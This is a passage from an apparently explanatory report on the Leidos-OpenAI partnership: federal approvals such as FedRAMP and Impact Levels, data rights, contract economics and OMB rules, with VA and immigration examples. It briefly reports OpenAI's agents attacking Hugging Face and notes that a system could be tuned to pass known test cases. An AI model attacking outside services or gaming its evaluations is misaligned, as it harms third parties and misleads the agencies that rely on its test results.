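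The evaluation set may be the most valuable part. OpenAI tells businesses that the data they gather by testing and correcting an AI system is "hard to copy" and "a valuable asset". An agency that didn't own its evaluation set would struggle to check a new model independently or to replace Leidos with another contractor. If Leidos owned the set, it could perhaps reuse lessons from one agency's cases in a product for another agency.

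OpenAI says it doesn't train its models on data sent through the API without the customer's explicit consent. But if Leidos holds the API account, Leidos is the customer, so the agency would want its contract to bar Leidos from consenting on the agency's behalf.

The companies haven't said how they would settle any of this. The answers would normally be in each contract's terms on data rights, which an outsider might be able to get through a freedom of information request. An agency could avoid much of the trouble by requiring Leidos to hand over the instructions, tool descriptions, test cases and logs in a form another contractor could use.

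## What must happen before OpenAI's models may handle government data?

Leidos promised a "secure configuration" for the models but didn't define it. Under federal rules, a cloud service that handles an agency's data generally needs a FedRAMP certification, and an agency official then has to accept the risk of the particular system that uses the service. The Pentagon requires its own additional approval, and classified data has to stay in separate clouds.

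The nearest official term is "secure configuration guide", a document in which a cloud supplier tells customers which settings to use. Draft rules from FedRAMP (2026) would require agencies to review that guide and choose the relevant settings. Tanner may not have meant anything this specific, but if he did, part of the work falls to the agency.

### What FedRAMP checks

FedRAMP saves agencies from each reviewing the same cloud service from scratch. The supplier assembles evidence about the service's security, an independent assessor examines it, and every agency can reuse the result. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* explains that both the law and White House budget office policy require agencies to use this process.

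An agency first rates its own system low, moderate or high, according to the harm that a leak, tampering or an outage would cause. FedRAMP used the same three labels for cloud services until its 2026 rules replaced them with classes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Class B corresponds to the old Low, C to Moderate and D to High. Class A is a temporary step for newcomers.

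The new labels also differ in meaning, because a class describes how much security information a supplier gives agencies. FedRAMP warns that it doesn't directly indicate how sensitive an agency's system is, so a Class C certificate doesn't settle whether a particular set of health records may go into a service. The official who decides has some room for judgement, but less evidence than Class D would provide.

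Suppliers can follow an older route, Rev5, or a newer one, 20x. Rev5 has usually required an agency to sponsor the supplier. Under 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, the supplier shows that it meets a set of "Key Security Indicators", and software does much of the checking. For example, an indicator might be that every administrator logs in with a second factor, which a program can verify every day. This suits a company that changes its product every few weeks. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

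The new route doesn't yet cover Class D, the top class. In July FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot 20x Class D in late 2026 and open it to suppliers in early 2027. In November FedRAMP announced changes to that phase, so the dates may move.

### The agency's own decision

A certified service still needs an authorization to operate, which is an agency official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a particular system. FedRAMP (2026) requires this for every federal system that uses a certified service. The authorization covers one agency's system, with its own users, data and connections, while certification covers a product that many agencies share.

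Under FedRAMP's draft rules, an agency at this stage must use the existing evidence and can't add security requirements for the supplier unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. That should save months of repeated paperwork, but it could also frustrate a cautious security office that wants, say, extra protection against prompt injection.

Keeping an approval current is harder for AI than for most software because the models change so often. Under the 2026 rules, a supplier must warn agencies 30 business days before a "transformative" change, one with substantial new security risks. It can report a lesser "adaptive" change up to 10 business days afterwards, and routine changes need no notice.

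OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026 and to federal customers a day later, under its existing certification, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). Unless OpenAI gave notice before the public release, it evidently didn't treat the new models as a transformative change. An agency could therefore approve a system with one model and soon find another offered in the same certified service. Developers can choose a fixed version of a model, but OpenAI doesn't offer older models in its government API, so an agency can't indefinitely keep using a version it has tested.

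Suppliers must also report security incidents. The deadline for the first notice ranges from 15 minutes to one business day after the event, depending on the class and severity. These reports cover actual or likely harm to the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. If an agent misreads a medical report and drafts a wrong finding, the supplier wouldn't normally have to report it, so the agency needs another way to catch such errors.

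### The Pentagon's levels

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) decides which cloud services may hold the Pentagon's data. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* describes four levels, with gaps in the numbering because the Pentagon merged level 3 into level 4 and never needed a level 1:

- Impact Level 2 (IL2) is for public information and information that isn't critical to a mission.
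- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files, which isn't secret but needs protection by law or policy.
- IL5 is for more sensitive unclassified information and for national security systems.
- IL6 is for classified information up to Secret.

Top Secret information falls outside this scale and has its own rules.

FedRAMP Moderate counts only towards the Defense Department's Impact Level 2 (IL2), according to Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026). For higher levels, the supplier needs a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency. This matters for Leidos's health business because Salesforce's *DoD IL4* lists protected health information as IL4 data, so a service with only FedRAMP Moderate can't hold soldiers' medical records.

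### OpenAI's own service

FedRAMP began to fast-track chatbots for federal workers in August 2025, and ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on its list. To qualify, a supplier had to show demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. FedRAMP (2025) gave early November as OpenAI's target for the Low level. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reported in September that the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public register of cloud services, listed ChatGPT as "in process".

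The later dates are hard to reconcile. The FedRAMP Marketplace dates OpenAI's certified status to 9 January 2026. But FedScoop described the company as in its "final stages" of approval on 22 January, and OpenAI (2026) didn't announce Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform until 27 April. Perhaps OpenAI reached Low on 9 January, was in the final stages of Moderate two weeks later, and FedRAMP then updated the level on the Marketplace without changing the date. Archived copies of the listing could be used to test this guess. Nextgov/FCW dates the first certification of a government version of ChatGPT to January 2025, which can't be right for this service because FedRAMP's review began in September 2025.

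OpenAI's own service now has a Class C (Moderate) certification from the 20x pilot, and the company has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the new rules. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, harshly criticized careless AI developers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the service stayed on the Marketplace.

The listing counts only one agency authorization, but that figure doesn't reliably show how many agencies use the service. The Department of Health and Human Services offers GPT-5.6 models to all its staff, and OpenAI says more than a million government employees, not all of them federal, have access to ChatGPT. Agencies are supposed to send FedRAMP their authorization letters, but some may not have done so, or may rely on approvals that the listing doesn't count.

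The certified version also lacks some features of the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that government ChatGPT supports only its chat mode, and that web search uses stored copies of pages. Software must send its requests to a separate government address. OpenAI's list of supported API functions omits vector stores, the indexes behind its ready-made document search, so Leidos would probably have to build its own. A demonstration that Leidos builds on the commercial platform might not work on the government one.

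### The same models in other companies' clouds

An agency doesn't have to get OpenAI's models from OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon run them in their own government clouds, under their own approvals:

| Service | Who runs it | Highest approval | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | OpenAI | FedRAMP Moderate | Announced April 2026 |
| Azure Government | Microsoft | FedRAMP High and IL5 | September 2024 |
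| Azure Government Secret | Microsoft | IL6 | February 2025 |
| Azure Government Top Secret | Microsoft | Top Secret, under intelligence community rules | Early 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud | Amazon | FedRAMP High and IL5 | Announced June 2026 |

The Microsoft dates come from Phillips (2025), *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, and the Amazon date comes from AWS (2026), *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*.

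OpenAI's unfinished FedRAMP approval was less of an obstacle in January 2026 than it sounds. Agencies had already had access to OpenAI's models at FedRAMP High through Microsoft for 16 months, and Leidos had been Microsoft's partner on generative AI since 2023. A week before the Leidos announcement, Microsoft brought GPT-5.2, then a recent OpenAI model, to both of its classified clouds, which it describes as air-gapped (Microsoft, 2026). This may be another source of the later claims about air-gapped systems. OpenAI and Leidos haven't said which company's cloud they intend to use.

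The drawback is that new models can arrive later. GPT-5.6 reached OpenAI's own federal customers on 10 July 2026, but Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) didn't announce it for Azure Government until 9 September. At the same time, Microsoft added a service for building and running agents. For many agencies, a higher level of approval is probably worth a two-month wait.

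ChatGPT Gov combines the two approaches. OpenAI supplies the application, but the agency installs and manages it in its own Microsoft cloud. The agency has more control but also does more of the maintenance.

### An agent that reads health records

Suppose the VA wants an agent that reads medical examination reports and drafts a summary for the person deciding a disability claim. Leidos would build the agent around an OpenAI model. (This is an illustration, and neither company has announced such a project.)

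The VA would first rate how much harm the system could cause. A leak would expose veterans' medical histories, and a bad summary could delay or reduce someone's benefits, so the rating might be moderate. It would more likely be high if the agent could change the record that doctors use when prescribing drugs, because a false entry there could kill a patient. OpenAI's own service might be enough for an agent rated moderate, but the VA would probably want a model in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud for one rated high.

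The approvals would then divide roughly like this:

| Part | Approval that covers it | What the VA still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | FedRAMP certification of the cloud service that runs it | Review the evidence and choose secure settings |
| Leidos's software, if it runs inside the VA's systems | The VA's authorization to operate | Test the software, its permissions and its logs |
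| Leidos's software, if Leidos sells it as a cloud service | A FedRAMP certification for Leidos's service, plus the VA's authorization | Review Leidos's evidence and that of the model service underneath |
| Connection to the health records | The VA's authorization to operate | Limit which records the agent can open |

It would therefore be misleading to call the whole agent "FedRAMP certified" just because the model's cloud service is. If a fault in Leidos's search tool returned another veteran's file, the model could copy a diagnosis from it into the summary even though OpenAI's service was working as designed. The certification of OpenAI's service does not cover Leidos's tool.

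The VA official either accepts the remaining risks, including prompt injection and reviewers who approve summaries without reading them, or refuses to let the system run. Accepting the security risks doesn't show that the summaries are accurate, so accuracy needs separate tests.

The VA can evidently buy a cloud service before the service has a FedRAMP certificate. In a July 2026 memo on cloud purchasing, VA (2026) told staff that a service must still meet the department's own security requirements before it goes into operation, whatever its FedRAMP status when purchased. A contract for an agent therefore doesn't prove that the agent is reading records.

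If the agent could also open serving soldiers' files in the health record that military and veterans' hospitals share, the Pentagon's rules would probably apply too. They would require at least IL4, which would rule out OpenAI's own service at its present level.

### What happens to the data afterwards

OpenAI extends its promise not to train on customers' data to the FedRAMP versions of ChatGPT and the API. FedRAMP's own condition for fast-tracking AI services is narrower. It requires that anything a model learns from an agency's data stay in that agency's environment unless the agency agrees otherwise, so a supplier could still train a custom model for one agency's use.

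A promise not to train on data doesn't require OpenAI to delete it. OpenAI says the government version has the same retention policies as ChatGPT Enterprise, but its help page doesn't say how many days data is kept. The page also gives no government exception to the API's default of storing responses for 30 days. An agency that needs a shorter period should get it in writing. As for where the data stays, Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* advertised US-only data residency under the OneGov offer that ended in September 2026.

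Different terms may apply if the model runs in another company's cloud. For example, OpenAI says that when customers use Codex through Amazon, Amazon Bedrock processes all their data. AWS advertises "zero operator access", meaning that its staff can't see what customers send. The agency would need to read Amazon's contract as well as OpenAI's.

Data can also accumulate in Leidos's software. A useful log of the health records agent would contain the passages the model read, so it would be a second collection of medical information. Deleting the log quickly protects veterans' privacy but makes it harder to find out why a claim went wrong. OpenAI's promises don't cover how long Leidos may keep the log, so the agency's contract with Leidos has to set a limit.

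### The CoreWeave agreement

On 30 July 2026, Leidos announced a separate collaboration with CoreWeave, a company that rents out the specialised chips on which AI models run, to provide computing for classified AI. CoreWeave plans to install its cloud platform in data centres that meet the government's standards for handling the most sensitive intelligence. Leidos would connect the platform to customers' systems, help get it accredited and handle cyber operations. The intended customers are the intelligence agencies and the Department of War.

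In their joint release, CoreWeave and Leidos envision features including secure environments for training and running models, tools for intelligence analysts, and links to military units with no network connection (CoreWeave, 2026). They don't mention OpenAI or its models, so there is no public evidence that OpenAI is part of the arrangement.

Leidos could still run some OpenAI models in CoreWeave's data centres without a new agreement with OpenAI, because the GPT OSS models are free to download and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. OpenAI would have to agree to place its main models there, and it has less reason to do so while Microsoft already offers OpenAI's models at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

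The project was also at an early stage. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reported that the companies hadn't yet signed the definitive agreements the project depended on, and that the main constraint was security clearance, not a shortage of chips. CoreWeave had announced only in October 2025 that it would seek FedRAMP and other government approvals. The joint release named no customer and gave no opening date. Classified contracts may never appear in public spending records, so the first public sign of progress might be a statement to investors from either company.

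## Who gains from the partnership, and how is the money made?

Neither company has published the partnership's financial terms, including what Leidos pays OpenAI and whether the two share any revenue. Leidos does disclose how it prices its contracts, and the type of contract largely determines who benefits when AI saves labour. If an agency pays by the hour, fewer hours mean less revenue for Leidos, but if it pays a fixed price, Leidos keeps the saving until the price is renegotiated.

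### What each company gets from the other

OpenAI could already sell ChatGPT to almost any agency through OneGov. Connecting a model to a depot's stock records is harder because OpenAI needs a contract that covers the work, engineers who are allowed into the building and people who understand the records. Leidos can supply all three from its existing contracts and cleared staff. Larson mentioned Leidos's "deployment expertise" when he explained the deal to FedScoop.

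OpenAI may also get useful feedback. Larson said at a conference in February 2026 that agencies can't deploy AI tools effectively without "meaningful feedback loops" to the teams that build them, according to Lyons-Burt. OpenAI doesn't normally train on API customers' data, so it may depend on an integrator's engineers to report problems, such as a model confusing two kinds of delivery date repeatedly.

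Leidos's gain is less obvious, because it could already buy OpenAI's models through the API or from Microsoft. It was never likely to build its own. In 2025 it spent $187 million of its own money, about 1% of its revenue, on research and development across all its businesses. Leidos probably gains most from the help of OpenAI's engineers, who should know better than anyone how the models tend to fail. OpenAI's name may also help Leidos sell to officials who use ChatGPT at home.

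### How the money could flow

In the simplest arrangement, an agency pays Leidos for a working system, and Leidos pays OpenAI for tokens out of that money. Leidos could instead buy access to the same models through Microsoft's or Amazon's government cloud. The cloud company would then collect the payment, and OpenAI would receive whatever their agreement provides.

An agency could also buy its own tokens under OneGov and pay Leidos only to build and run the system. The agency would avoid any Leidos markup on tokens, but it would have to cover the extra cost if the agents used far more tokens than expected.

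The companies may have agreed on a volume discount, a referral fee or payment for the time of OpenAI's engineers, but there is no public evidence of any of these. USAspending.gov lists some subcontracts, but a supply agreement that serves many contracts may never appear there.

Some agencies may already be paying for part of Leidos's own use of ChatGPT. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays Leidos's direct costs, a share of its indirect costs, and a fee. The indirect costs could include software licences for Leidos's staff.

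### The same job under different contracts

Suppose a job takes 100,000 hours. Leidos charges $120 an hour and each hour costs it $105, so the agency pays $12 million and Leidos makes a profit of $1.5 million. Then AI cuts the hours by 20% and costs $0.3 million to run. (These figures are invented to show the incentives.)

The labour now costs Leidos $8.4 million instead of $10.5 million. With the AI included, the total is $8.7 million, so the job has become $1.8 million cheaper to do. Who gets that $1.8 million depends on the contract:

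| Type of contract | Agency pays | Leidos's costs | Leidos's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type, before AI | $12.0 million | $10.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Hourly, agency pays for the AI | $9.9 million | $8.7 million | $1.2 million |
| Hourly, Leidos pays for the AI | $9.6 million | $8.7 million | $0.9 million |
| Costs plus a fixed fee | $10.2 million | $8.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Costs plus an incentive fee | $11.1 million | $8.7 million | $2.4 million |
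| Fixed price | $12.0 million | $8.7 million | $3.3 million |

The table has two rows for hourly contracts because these contracts pay a set rate for labour and reimburse some other direct costs, which might or might not include the AI. With an incentive fee, the government and the contractor share any saving against a target cost according to a formula, and the table assumes an even split.

Under hourly billing, using AI leaves Leidos worse off. Its revenue from labour falls from $12 million to $9.6 million, and its profit falls by 40% if it also has to pay for the AI. It could recover some of this by moving staff to other projects. At a profit of $15 an hour, the 20,000 hours saved would earn $0.3 million elsewhere, but only if there is other work to do. The example slightly understates the fall in profit, because the cost of managers and offices wouldn't drop by 20% just because the job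 took 20% fewer hours.

At a fixed price, the profit more than doubles, but Leidos takes on more risk. If checking and correcting the agent's work pushed the job to 112,000 hours, Leidos would make a small loss. It would also have to pay for any unexpectedly high token use. In this example, Leidos would do better without the AI if the AI cost more than $2.1 million, seven times the estimate.

A contractor on a fixed price therefore has a good reason to limit token use or switch to a cheaper model. That is fine if the cheaper model does the job equally well, but if the contract doesn't specify how accurate the work must be, the agency could pay the same price for worse work.

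OpenAI, by contrast, generally earns more when agents use more tokens. But it would receive at most $0.3 million from this $12 million job, or 2.5%. To build a large business this way, it would need a great many such contracts or much heavier use on each one.

Leidos earns a fairly small share of its revenue from hourly work. According to *Note 4—Revenues*, 13% of its 2025 revenue came from hourly contracts and similar ones that pay for a set amount of effort. About 43% came from firm fixed-price contracts and 44% from contracts that reimburse costs or share savings against a target.

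Firm fixed-price contracts brought in about 60% of revenue in Leidos's Health & Civil segment but only 28% in National Security & Digital, its largest segment. Automation should therefore raise Leidos's profits more readily in medical examinations than in much of its intelligence and IT work.

### Why Leidos welcomes fixed prices

When Bell spoke to investors in February 2026, many of them feared that AI would make it easy for customers to write their own software. Bell acknowledged the fear but described AI as one more commercial technology for Leidos to adopt. He made his "beta tester" remark in this context. According to Washington Technology, he also said that AI could help customers move money from maintenance to "high-value mission outcomes", which he described as Leidos's business.

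Where Leidos bills by the hour, AI that reduces the work could also reduce its revenue, but new projects might make up the loss. An agency that saves $2.4 million on maintaining old software might pay Leidos the same amount to build something new. But the agency could also give the new work to a competitor, or Congress could cut the agency's budget.

By August, Bell was emphasising fixed prices. On that month's earnings call, Leidos (2026) said it was "almost a weekly occurrence" for a customer to ask for an unsolicited proposal to convert existing work to a fixed price. (An unsolicited proposal is one a company submits when there is no formal competition.) Bell said Leidos sometimes starts these conversations itself, and that the administration is keen on contracts that pay for outcomes.

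Chris Cage, the finance chief, added that the fixed-price share of Leidos's work had grown over time. Leidos also wants to sell new software at a fixed price, including a tool called Parkade. Neither executive said how many of the weekly requests had led to a contract.

Leidos has a clear financial reason to welcome firm fixed-price contracts because, according to its annual report, they are generally more profitable than hourly and cost-reimbursement ones. In its 2025 results, Leidos credited its higher earnings partly to "increased efficiencies on certain fixed price programs". Leidos didn't attribute those efficiencies to AI, and its financial year ended almost three weeks before the OpenAI announcement.

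Leidos's profitability showed no obvious jump in 2026. Its adjusted profit margin, before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, was 14.1% in 2025, and in August the company still expected a margin in the mid-13% range for 2026.

*Leidos (NYSE:LDOS) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results* (Lincoln, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $4.63 billion, slightly below the $4.71 billion that analysts expected, and earnings per share $0.58 above their forecast. Automating work done at a fixed price could produce that combination, but so could ordinary cost-cutting or a few unusually profitable contracts.

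### When the taxpayer shares the saving

If the fixed price stays at $12 million, the agency in the example saves nothing. Taxpayers share the saving only if the agency accounts for AI when it sets the price. Any price between $10.2 million and $12 million would leave both sides at least as well off as before, and a price of $11.1 million would split the saving equally.

The agency may find it difficult to know how large the saving is. If Leidos tests AI on its own staff first, it will have a good idea of how many hours a job now takes, while the agency will mostly have records of how long the job used to take. If the agency then converts the work to a fixed price based on those records, it could keep paying the old cost for years.

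The law requires contractors to certify their cost and pricing data in some negotiations, which should help. An agency could also run a short pilot before it agrees to a price, or require Leidos to keep reporting its hours even though they no longer affect the bill. Even without these protections, a fixed price gives an agency a predictable budget and protects it if the AI fails.

Otherwise, the agency may have to wait for the next competition. A rival that also uses AI could then bid $10.5 million for the job in the example, and Leidos would probably have to cut its price to keep the work.

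The medical examinations Leidos performs for the VA, about 2.8 million a year, show how savings can reach the government sooner. On the August call, Leidos said it had saved money with technology on its main domestic contract and had worked with the VA to apply those savings to two other examination contracts. Cage said Leidos had priced the savings into those two contracts and expected some of the same in the next competition for the domestic one.

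The VA had some leverage, because that competition was approaching and the department had recently decided to suspend incentive payments to all its examination contractors for the rest of 2026. But Leidos doesn't seem to have given up all of the savings, since it expected an operating margin of around 20% in its health segment for the second half of the year. Leidos attributed the savings to "technology and innovation", without mentioning AI or OpenAI.

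Taxpayers can also benefit without paying less. If the VA pays the same price but veterans get their examinations two weeks sooner, that could easily be worth more to them than a small discount. But the VA would have to require the faster service in the contract, or Leidos would have little reason to provide it.

### Could agencies buy the models and do without Leidos?

An agency could avoid this bargaining by buying models from OpenAI and having its own staff connect them to its systems. Leidos already faces a similar problem with MHS GENESIS, the military's electronic health record. On the August call, Scott Mikus, an analyst at Melius Research, asked about reports that the Defense Health Agency planned to handle the next phase of integration itself.

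Bell agreed that this was part of a trend. He said many agencies wanted to take integration in-house and buy commercial technology directly, and he expected that to continue.

MHS GENESIS shows how an integrator can make itself unnecessary. Leidos developed the system and deployed it around the world under a ten-year contract. Now that it works, the agency can buy the underlying software from the companies that make it. The same could happen with an AI agent. Once Leidos had built the tools and tests for an agent, an agency that owned them could pay OpenAI for tokens and run the agent itself.

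Bell replied that agencies don't have enough people to do everything. Leidos would continue to maintain and improve MHS GENESIS under a bridge contract, which keeps a service going temporarily until the agency settles on a new contract. It would also move on to what he called "higher-level mission systems integration". He concluded that "very little has changed".

The bridge contract supports Bell's argument in the short term, especially since the agency awarded it without competition. But it shows only that the agency can't replace Leidos quickly, not that it will still need Leidos in five years. Bell also has an interest in reassuring investors. AI weakens his argument about staffing, because if coding agents let ten engineers do the work of thirty, an agency needs fewer people to bring the work in-house.

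OpenAI can also reach agencies on its own. Besides its Pentagon pilot, it was planning in June 2026 to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, according to *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July* (Edwards, 2026).

*IBM Validates OpenAI's Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*, by the research firm Forrester, notes that OpenAI has been trying to build its own workforce to deploy its models for customers. But Forrester thinks OpenAI still needs service companies to reach enough customers. So OpenAI could supply Leidos and, on some jobs, compete with it.

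Agencies will probably buy chatbots and simple agents directly, because those need little integration. Bell's case is stronger for old or classified systems, where few people know how the parts fit together and an error could stop essential work. Even there, the history of MHS GENESIS suggests that an integrator's position weakens once it has built the system.

### Why it matters that neither side is tied

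Leidos isn't tied to OpenAI, as its earlier partnership with Microsoft shows, so OpenAI isn't guaranteed a role in every AI project that Leidos wins. If an agency prefers a model from Google or Anthropic, Leidos can presumably supply that instead.

Leidos's competitors have similar arrangements with OpenAI. Booz Allen (2026) said in its June announcement that it and OpenAI would share "mission and model insights" and described a feedback loop between OpenAI's developers and the people who use the models in the field. Larson had asked for much the same thing in February.

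The IBM agreement of August 2026 looks more extensive. IBM (2026) said the companies would sell together and create products for particular industries, including government. IBM is also adding OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Codex and ChatGPT Work to the platform its consultants use. Edwards reports that IBM will set up a dedicated OpenAI practice, send teams of engineers and consultants to customers, and join OpenAI's "Elite" tier of partners. The companies didn't disclose the financial details, according to *IBM OpenAI Partner to Accelerate Enterprise AI Deployment*.

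These agreements make it hard for Leidos to win a contract just by offering OpenAI's models. It has to show that it knows the agency's systems better than its rivals do. Agencies benefit because if Leidos, Booz Allen and IBM can all bid with the same model, each has a reason to pass on some of the savings. OpenAI gets paid whichever of them wins, as long as the winner uses its models.

Leidos risks helping its competitors by teaching OpenAI about its work. If engineers from the two companies discover how to make an agent read military purchasing records reliably, OpenAI could use what it learned to improve its products, which Booz Allen and IBM also use. The agreement may forbid this or limit it to general lessons, but neither company has published the relevant terms.

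If an agency asks Leidos to recommend a model, Leidos might have a financial reason to favor OpenAI, such as a discount or fee it wouldn't get from another supplier. Federal rules can bar a contractor from work if it has a conflict of interest that it can't adequately mitigate. Since the terms of the partnership are secret, the agency would have to ask Leidos what it receives from OpenAI before relying on its recommendation.

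## What limits how agencies may use the AI, and who answers for mistakes?

An agency that uses an AI agent must test it, accept its risks and handle complaints, even if a contractor built it. Leidos would answer to the agency under their contract, and OpenAI would answer to Leidos under an agreement that neither company has published. The strictest federal rules cover only AI that heavily influences decisions about matters such as rights or safety, and they exempt national security systems. For those systems, the limits depend much more on what the supplier and the government agree to. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over such limits in 2026.

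### High-impact AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules. In April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and reserved the strict requirements for "high-impact" uses. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. The memo applies to AI used on an agency's behalf, so it would cover an AI agent that Leidos ran for an agency.

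Vought listed 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, decisions on benefits, and risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and immigration. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

Whether a use is high-impact therefore depends largely on the words "a principal basis". A use can be high-impact even if a person approves the result, but Vought also accepted that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. The federal personnel office used this distinction in August 2026. Hiring is on the list, yet the office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Other agencies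 could describe their AI agents as "support" in the same way.

Since 3 April 2026, an agency with a high-impact use has had to follow these minimum practices or stop using the AI:

- Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions.
- Write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the cost and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
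- Keep monitoring the system, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight.
- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- Let users and the public comment on the system, where appropriate.

Agencies can be excused from the listed requirements in two ways. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, although people should be able to opt out when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary as far as the law allows.

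Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices as well.

OMB's memo M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is a component of a national security system. The legal definition includes systems for intelligence work, commanding forces and controlling weapons, but helping the military isn't enough to make a routine logistics or payroll system qualify. The memo could therefore apply to the AI agent that checked hydraulic valves at a military depot, although that agent might never appear in a public inventory.

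### Rules that go into the contract

M-25-22 requires agencies to involve legal, privacy and civil liberties staff when they plan an AI purchase, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. In M-25-21, Vought also advised agencies to keep the rights to their data and to any improvements to it, such as labelling. An agency could cite this advice in a dispute with Leidos over who owns an evaluation set made from the agency's old cases.

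A third memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires contracts for language models to address two principles. The model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and the developer shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. An agency must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, documentation about the model and a way to report bad outputs. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

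These terms must appear in any new solicitation or order for a language model. A new task order under an older Leidos contract would presumably count as an order, so it would need the terms too. M-26-04 doesn't cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration, which probably excludes much of Leidos's daily use of ChatGPT.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency can ask for more, including bias test results, but it doesn't have to. It should make compliance a condition of payment so that it can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem.

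GSA has added its own contract clause, effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. The clause covers agentic systems. Unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, it doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only internally and the government neither receives nor accesses the tool.

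Under the clause, the government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report within seven calendar days a material change that makes the model noticeably worse or less safe. Leidos may find this deadline hard to meet because it would depend on OpenAI to tell it about the change. FedRAMP lets a cloud supplier report some changes up to 10 business days afterwards. If the seven days are counted from the change itself, Leidos could miss its deadline before OpenAI's notice was due.

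The prime contractor is responsible for implementing the clause and must pass its requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data. It must also report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If Leidos sent an agency's data to OpenAI's API, OpenAI would be such a subcontractor. But if Leidos used the same model in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft would handle the data, and the clause might not apply to OpenAI.

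### Summarising a veteran's medical file

One VA agent drafts medical summaries for disability claims. Decisions on benefits are on OMB's list, so the VA would have to treat the agent as high-impact unless it could show that the summary wasn't a principal basis for the decision. That might be true if claims officers read the whole file and used the summary as an index. But an officer with 20 minutes for a 900-page file would probably base the decision on the summary. The VA could check by counting how often officers open the original pages.

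The VA would be responsible for testing. It probably can't inspect OpenAI's model directly, but Vought allows an agency to test a model by sending it questions, or by giving the vendor test cases and receiving the results. The VA would be safer sending the questions itself, because a vendor that has seen the test cases can tune the system to pass them. Leidos could help run the tests, but the independent reviewer would have to come from the VA.

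M-26-04 is relevant even to medical summaries, which have little to do with politics. If two doctors disagree about whether a knee injury began during military service, a truthful summary has to mention both opinions. If it confidently reported only one, the veteran could lose the claim even if every sentence in the summary were true.

The veteran could appeal through the VA's existing system, which satisfies the memo if the VA adapts it to cover decisions made with AI. Suppose the agent leaves out a hearing test and the VA rejects the claim for lack of evidence. The veteran can resend the test and perhaps win without learning that the agent had missed it. The VA would then have corrected one claim but might not check thousands of others for the same mistake.

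Finding the cause would be easier if the VA kept the summary. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI output may become a federal record when an agency relies on it to make a decision or puts it into an agency system. A summary in the claim file would probably qualify. But an agency may be able to destroy an earlier draft once the next version exists, and that draft could be the only evidence that a reviewer deleted something important. The VA would be wise to keep both the draft and the final summary until the time to appeal has passed.

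### Ranking people for immigration enforcement

Suppose an immigration agency has 10,000 names, and its officers can visit 200 people a week. An AI agent reads case files, addresses and court records, then ranks the names. Neither OpenAI nor Leidos has announced such a project. OMB's list includes risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and some assessments of foreign nationals related to immigration and detention, so the agency would very likely have to start by presuming that the ranking is high-impact.

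It might argue that the ranking only helps the officer, who checks each name before a visit. That argument would be weak, because the ranking determines which names the officer sees. At 200 visits a week, the person at the top of the list could be arrested within days, while the person at the bottom would have almost a year.

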